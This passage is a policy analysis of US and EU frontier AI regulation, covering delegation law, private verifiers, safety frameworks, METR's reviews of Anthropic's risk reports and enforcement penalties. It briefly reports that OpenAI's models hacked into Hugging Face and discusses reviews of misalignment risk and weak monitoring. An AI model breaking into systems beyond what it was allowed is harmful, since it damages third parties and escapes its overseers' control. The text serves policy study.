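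A federal appeals court applied this rule in November 2022 to a law that let a private authority write safety and doping rules for horse racing. The court struck down the arrangement because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024, the same court accepted the amended rulemaking system but objected to the authority's enforcement powers. The Supreme Court later told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of the FCC decision.

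The FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers looks fairly safe legally under these cases, because verifiers give opinions and the government issues any orders. It would be less safe if the licensing rule made the verifiers' findings binding and developers could not appeal to the under secretary.

The table turns the four questions into drafting advice. The wordings are illustrations.

| Legal question | What the statute needs | Illustrative wording |
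|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | A purpose and limits | "The under secretary shall set minimum framework requirements to reduce catastrophic risk, on the subjects listed in this section only." |
| Major questions | Any far-reaching power, in plain words | "The requirements may include a test score above which a developer may not release a model." |
| *Loper Bright* | An instruction to define disputed terms | "The under secretary shall define 'substantial modification' and 'loss of control' by rule." |
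| Private delegation | Government control over binding decisions | "The under secretary may change or set aside any verifier's finding that binds a developer." |

Drafters should also plan for the possibility that a court strikes down the federal duties, perhaps on free speech grounds. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act does not make its preemption of state law depend on those duties surviving, so states might still be unable to enforce their own. Adding a sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties are struck down would fix this.

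### A regulator that answers to the president

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has to assume that the president controls any office that enforces rules against AI companies. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary.

An administration that disliked the FRONTIER Act could substantially weaken it without openly defying it. It could set extremely low minimum requirements. It could also make the licensing terms so strict that no verifier qualified, in which case the verification duty would never begin. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds that decide which companies it covers. The new thresholds would still have to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but an official could interpret that group narrowly. An administration that wanted more control over AI companies could stretch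 the same powers to get it.

This is a strong argument for putting more detail in the statute. If the bill listed its minimum requirements, they would bind developers whoever was president, and a president who wanted weaker ones would have to persuade Congress. A definition in a statute is also immune to several legal challenges that can defeat one in a regulation, and it lasts longer than one in an executive order. President Biden's 2023 order on AI carefully defined the models it covered, but that definition lost its effect when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

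The opposing argument is that Congress is bad at correcting its mistakes. An amendment usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress took more than two years to move the railroads' braking deadline after auditors warned that it was unrealistic. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

The statute should set the list of risks, the reporting deadlines, the records a developer must keep and the penalties, because these should change slowly and are what a hostile administration would most like to weaken. Test methods and security controls change faster, so an agency should write them, with a default in the statute that applies until it does. Biden's order similarly set default thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

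### Did officials hold back models on unpublished criteria?

In the summer of 2026, several news organizations reported that the administration was controlling the release of new models under unpublished criteria. The evidence supports this for June and early July but does not show a continuing system in which every release needs approval.

In the clearest case, the government issued a legal order in June placing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

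The government put softer pressure on OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), relying on an anonymous source, reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Sam Altman told employees about the limited release and said it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The model came out on July 9, two weeks after the report. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the government take a rival's models off the market.

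A week later, CNBC reported that officials had also begun to decide which companies could use the newest models before their wider release. The story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The June executive order is consistent with both accounts, because it disclaims any mandatory licensing but provides for developers and the government to choose early users together.

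Since then, the best-documented restraint has come from companies. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public the day after signing the White House accord and voluntarily gave the government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The officials may have been right about the danger, since OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. But nobody outside the process can tell what standard officials applied in June or whether they treated both companies alike. The secrecy of the later voluntary framework also favors large developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. Firms that missed the briefing may stay out of the review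 because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

A statute can keep test questions secret and still require officials to publish their criteria and give reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, each emergency order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress would receive a copy. At a hearing, the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. These requirements would be a clear improvement on what happened in June.

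### Private verifiers

Ball would have private bodies set the standards, because agencies are slow and politically exposed. The government would authorize and oversee several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could choose to join one, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be safe from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball asks why regulation should be a government monopoly when people distrust monopolies in most other valuable services.

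Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, which matters if checking AI requires using AI, and Congress often underfunds them. Ball gives the example of the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. It still uses outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. He also thinks developers would share security information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use it against them.

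The customers in this market are the companies being regulated, so if two certifiers offer the same legal protection, a developer has a reason to pick the more lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. One effective safeguard would be to end a developer's legal protection if its certifier lost its license. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

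Exchanging liability for certification also weakens a developer's incentive to add safeguards that the certifier doesn't require. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it an average of $100 million a year and that certification costs $60 million, so it joins and saves $40 million. Before joining, it would have paid $20 million for an extra safeguard that halved its losses from lawsuits. After joining, the safeguard saves it nothing, so it will probably install the safeguard only if the certifier insists. A developer that expects to lose only $30 million a year, because victims struggle to prove their cases, will not join, however dangerous its models are. Opt-in certification would therefore be weak as the main defense against catastrophe, though it could work well for frequent, provable harms such as fraud.

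The FRONTIER Act would require verification for very large developers. Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. They could hire specialists for parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it, and the bill would ban material misrepresentations in their reports. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. Yet each developer would hire its own verifier, and perhaps five companies would need one, so a verifier that lost a client for being strict could lose a fifth of its business. Today's voluntary evaluators are in an even weaker position because, as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit their access or stop using them.

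The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly things can turn out when a regulator depends on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people in this program at Boeing. Two of the new planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

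In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the program much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know this. In 2020, a House committee found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

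The same system of delegation had helped certify many safe aircraft, and the FAA had too few engineers to do all the work itself. Congress had pushed it to delegate more in a law enacted less than a month before the first crash. After the crashes, Congress kept the program but tightened the FAA's control over it. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, forbids those employees' managers to interfere, and makes manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS.

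Unlike Boeing's delegates, an AI verifier would be an outside firm, so a developer could not discipline the verifier's staff. But the developer could still replace the firm, which might have much the same effect. Congress could have the under secretary assign verifiers, or it could require contracts that last several years and end early only with the government's consent. The under secretary would also need enough experts to repeat some assessments. The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for this, which may be a worse flaw than any in its wording.

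### Europe's code and standards

The EU has tried two ways of writing the detail for its AI Act. For general-purpose models, the European Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice, and about a thousand participants, including companies and academics, commented on it. The first full draft came out in November 2024. The experts finished the final version on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline of May 2 and 23 days before the Act's duties for these models began to apply.

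Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which is voluntary, but those that refuse have to show it some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code can be much more specific than the Act because nobody has to follow it. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

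For high-risk uses such as hiring software, the EU relied on formal technical standards. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's main standards organizations to write them by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for many of these systems by up to 16 months, largely because the standards were not ready. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. Delaying duties until standards are ready gives companies an incentive to write the standards slowly, and legislators should avoid creating that incentive.

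The code was faster mainly because a small group of experts could settle disagreements, whereas a standards committee needs broad consensus. It had its own problems with influence, and campaigners complained that developers got private workshops with the drafters. Still, the code is the better model for frontier AI. In an American version, outside experts could draft an optional code for the under secretary to review, change and approve, which should also satisfy the private-delegation cases. The statutory duty would start on a fixed date whether or not the code was ready.

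If Congress relies on technical standards, it should adopt a particular edition. A law that required developers to follow whatever a private body published next would let that body change what the law requires. Federal agencies already treat a new edition as binding only once they adopt it.

### Keeping the detail current

Computing thresholds are the detail most likely to go out of date. American export controls in the 1990s, for example, defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the Institute for Law & AI says the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

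A fixed compute threshold for AI can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more small companies whose models are no longer at the frontier. But developers also learn to get more out of each operation, an improvement Ball puts at around 400 percent a year. Even at a fourfold gain each year, a model trained two years from now with about 6 × 10^24 operations could match one that needs 10^26 today, and would fall far below the threshold.

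The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the under secretary can correct for covering too many companies but not too few. The European Commission can amend its threshold as technology changes. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, and the original number would have stayed in force until the agency did so. But the bill also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could have changed that figure. If training had become cheap enough, the agency could not have kept powerful models covered.

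Letting an agency change a threshold's number may not be enough. Some thresholds missed early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball concludes that the law should regulate companies instead of models, because companies change less quickly, and the FRONTIER Act's spending tests partly do this. The statute could also let the agency switch to another measure. To limit that power, it could list the permitted measures, such as computing power, research spending and test results, and require the agency to choose whichever best identifies models that pose catastrophic risks.

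A yearly review helps only if it must end in a decision. An agency could easily satisfy a duty to "consider" new evidence with a short report. The statute should instead require the agency to publish a decision to keep, change or drop each technical requirement, with reasons, because a court can enforce a discrete duty like that. Congress can also overturn a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, with simple majorities in both houses, if the president signs the resolution. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law, so a hasty vote against one version of a safety test could block a better version.

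A president can veto a bill that takes power from an agency, but cannot veto Congress's failure to renew a power that has an expiry date. Congress could therefore set the under secretary's broadest powers to expire after five years, so a president who wanted to keep them would have to negotiate. But expiry dates can also end useful laws by accident. The federal program that made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick renewal, and more than two years later Congress still had not restored it. An AI law should put expiry dates on particular tests and discretionary powers, but not on the duties to test and report.

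An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Elected legislators therefore still decide whom the law binds, but updates are slow. If they accepted the first recommendation and passed an ordinary bill in September 2027, the change would take effect in January 2028, a year after the department proposed it.

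California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it may well act on good advice. Congress is less dependable. A federal version would work better if the under secretary issued the change as a rule that took effect after 90 days unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

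## Checking compliance with AI safety duties

A well-drafted duty does little if nobody can tell whether developers obey it. How someone finds out depends on the form of the duty.

| Form | How to judge compliance | Records | Access | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Inspect whether the developer did the named thing | Dated logs and test transcripts | Mostly the records | Inspectors with some technical training |
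| Performance standard | Measure the result again | Test settings and the exact model version | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | Testers who can repeat the measurement |
| Safety framework | Compare what the developer did with what it wrote | Every version of the framework, test results, and notes of release decisions | Internal systems and the staff who made the decisions | Auditors working with AI specialists |
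| Duty of care | Ask experts whether the precautions were reasonable | Risk assessments, and the precautions the developer rejected, with their costs | The model, its safeguards and the staff | Independent experts, and a judge or regulator to choose between them |

If a law required 100 attempts at each question in the hypothetical Pathogen Methods Test, an inspector could ask for the stored transcripts and count them. The inspector could then read only a random sample. If the developer had misreported one result in 20, a sample of 50 would include at least one false result 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). The inspector should also confirm that the developer tested the model it released, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Inspection is cheap because the inspector doesn't have to judge whether the test is any good, but this also means that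 a developer can pass inspection with a useless test.

An auditor checks compliance with a safety framework by listing the company's conditional promises, finding out when each condition arose, and looking at what the company did next. This is straightforward if the company has promised not to sell a model that scores above 20 percent on a named test until its filters block 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests, but impossible if the company has written only that it may consider further safeguards as appropriate.

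Compliance with a duty of care takes the most judgment to check. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $200 million a year and prevented $500 million of expected harm by cutting the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, so a developer that left it out would look careless. But if a second expert estimated that it cut the chance only to 1.7 percent, it would prevent just $150 million of expected harm, and leaving it out would look reasonable. The estimates differ by 0.7 percentage points, and there may be no data to show which is right. The developer's own notes from the time are often the best evidence, because they show what it knew and why it rejected the safeguard.

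### What developers have promised in writing

Most frontier AI laws rely on safety frameworks, so it matters how much those frameworks commit a developer to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

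Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion, and called this the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
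| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is more informative than the low scores. A developer can fairly object that a standard borrowed from nuclear power is too demanding for such a young field, but would find it harder to call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

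The vague wording matters most to anyone checking compliance. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

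The study scored written commitments, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. It gave credit more for having a commitment than for the commitment's quality, and the scoring involved judgment. It also came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved the frameworks.

### Anthropic's two documents

Critics have accused Anthropic of keeping one framework for the law and another for its own use, and the company's documents confirm that it has two. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The company announced that it would use its new Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which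 dates from 2023, would remain voluntary.

Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted the voluntary policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law or goes beyond it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company also wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk, rather than covering every legal obligation.

Anthropic has named the compliance framework as the one that SB 53 obliges it to follow, so breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy would probably not violate that duty. Anthropic could still violate SB 53 if the promise misled the public, because the law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

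Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked on AI legislation for the advocacy group Encode, calls Anthropic's compliance framework the weaker of the two and says it contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the criticism and reports that Dario Amodei defended both the framework and recent changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, so if Calvin is right, whether Anthropic's complies depends on how little a company can write and still count as having described its approach.

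When Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments later, but this applies only to commitments in the legally binding framework. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the 2026 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy as a plan that the company can change at any time.

Still, if companies had to merge the two documents, every sentence of the voluntary policy could expose them to a fine, and their lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious promises. A better rule would let a company keep both documents but require it to state clearly which promises are binding, and would set minimum contents for the binding document.

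### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has also let outsiders check more of its work than the law requires. The nonprofit evaluator METR published two reviews of the company's August 2026 risk report, and they show how much a reviewer's access matters.

The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on October 20 and dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

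Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

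A regulator should find this worrying even though the reviewers agreed with the company. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the finding becomes less reassuring as the models improve. The differences between the two versions of the report are also a practical reason to give regulators the unredacted one.

METR had much better access for its second review, published on November 5, which examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible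 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot fully check that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was studying. METR had at least secured the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and a statute could give every evaluator the same right.

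Even with better access, researchers at both organizations still had to use judgment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and they remained very unsure how to combine it.

Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The two later reviews weaken the first point somewhat, because a reviewer too close to Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence far from adequate. They do not answer the other points. Anthropic has promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, but a company can withdraw a promise, which is the main reason to put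 such access into law.

METR's criticism has had some effect. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. But METR was judging whether Anthropic's claims about risk were sound, not whether the company had complied with SB 53. A company could follow its framework and still produce a weak risk assessment.

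### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months with no publicly known enforcement action, and New York's RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The lack of known cases in California may mean that developers are complying, or that officials are not looking closely enough to notice violations.

The closest thing to a case began in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had noted that it was legally unclear what would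 count as a violation of a company's own framework. An official who could require developers to clarify ambiguous promises before a release would prevent many such disputes.

### Fines, court orders and blocked releases

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have allowed the same amount for each day a violation lasted. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies each maximum to a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue. The last row assumes that officials keep a new model off the market for 90 days and that the model would have brought in 40 percent of the company's revenue.

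| Sanction | Cost | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million | 0.02% |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | 1.8% |
| Maximum EU fine | $150 million | 3% |
| 90-day block on the new model | About $490 million in lost sales | About 10% |

The company earns $1 million in less than two hours. Suppose it could gain $100 million by skipping a month of required testing and thinks it has an even chance of getting caught. It would pay an average of $0.5 million with a single fine, $45 million with daily fines and $75 million under the EU maximum, so it would profit from breaking the law in all three cases. The block would cost it an average of about $245 million in sales. Even if only half of that were profit, the company would do better to run the tests.

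Better detection deters violations only if the penalty is large enough. If the company were certain to be caught, the EU fine would deter it, but 90 days of daily fines would still cost less than it gained from the violation. Fixed fines also matter less as a company grows. A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of $50 billion in revenue, while a percentage fine or a block on a major product remains just as serious.

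These figures leave out bad publicity, lost contracts and the reluctance of most managers to break the law. They also cover only one violation. If a court counted every broken promise on every model separately, the total under SB 53 could be much higher, but no one yet knows how a court would count. The small fines are probably enough to make a developer publish a document or report an incident on time, because doing so costs little, but they are a weak reason to delay a valuable product.

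With a court order, a company cannot simply pay and carry on. A judge can order a developer to finish a test or hand over records, and can punish disobedience as contempt, with fines that rise until the developer complies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, although California's attorney general might be able to get an order under the state's general unfair competition law. A new statute should expressly authorize such orders.

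The power to block a release can prevent harm, and blocking a more valuable model costs its developer more. But this penalty is far too severe for a late report, and an official with no milder option may do nothing. Drafters should reserve this power for dangerous releases and for developers that refuse to run required tests, and provide fines and court orders for other violations.

### Signs of compliance on paper only

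Some firms in older industries produced every document the law required without becoming safer, and AI developers can do the same. One warning sign is a threshold that changes as a model approaches it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. METR thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning line for automated AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and concluded that the models seemed to have passed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

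A company may have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, since early ones were often crude, and the new version may be stricter. A checker can test whether the change weakened the threshold by applying the old version to the new model. If the old version would have triggered a safeguard and the new one does not, the company should have to show that it decided on the change before it saw the test results. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify material changes to the frameworks it requires, but it does not cover changes to a separate voluntary policy.

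Another sign is a series of risk reports that never change a decision. Reports that find no problems may mean that the models are safe, so the auditor should ask the developer what result would have stopped its last release. If the developer cannot answer, it was not really testing whether the model was safe to release. The developer should also be able to name products it delayed or restricted because of what it found. For example, Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. An auditor could compare that account with the company's records.

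The third sign is an evaluator who cannot get records. In November METR saw evidence that the public did not, which is a smaller problem than if METR had not seen it either. In October METR had only Anthropic's own report and could not tell what the company had left out. An evaluator's report should therefore list every record the evaluator requested but did not receive.

Supporters of disclosure laws reply that even a weak duty is useful because it creates evidence. A dated framework shows what a company knew about a danger and what it thought it should do. If the company ignores its own safeguards and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyers can often use the framework to argue that the company was negligent, although breaking an internal rule does not prove negligence by itself. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, and employees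 can report a broken promise more easily if it was made in writing. A developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do, may also be liable to investors for false statements about its safety practices.

This is a good reason to prefer a weak duty to none. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the risk of being sued gives a company another reason to promise as little as possible.
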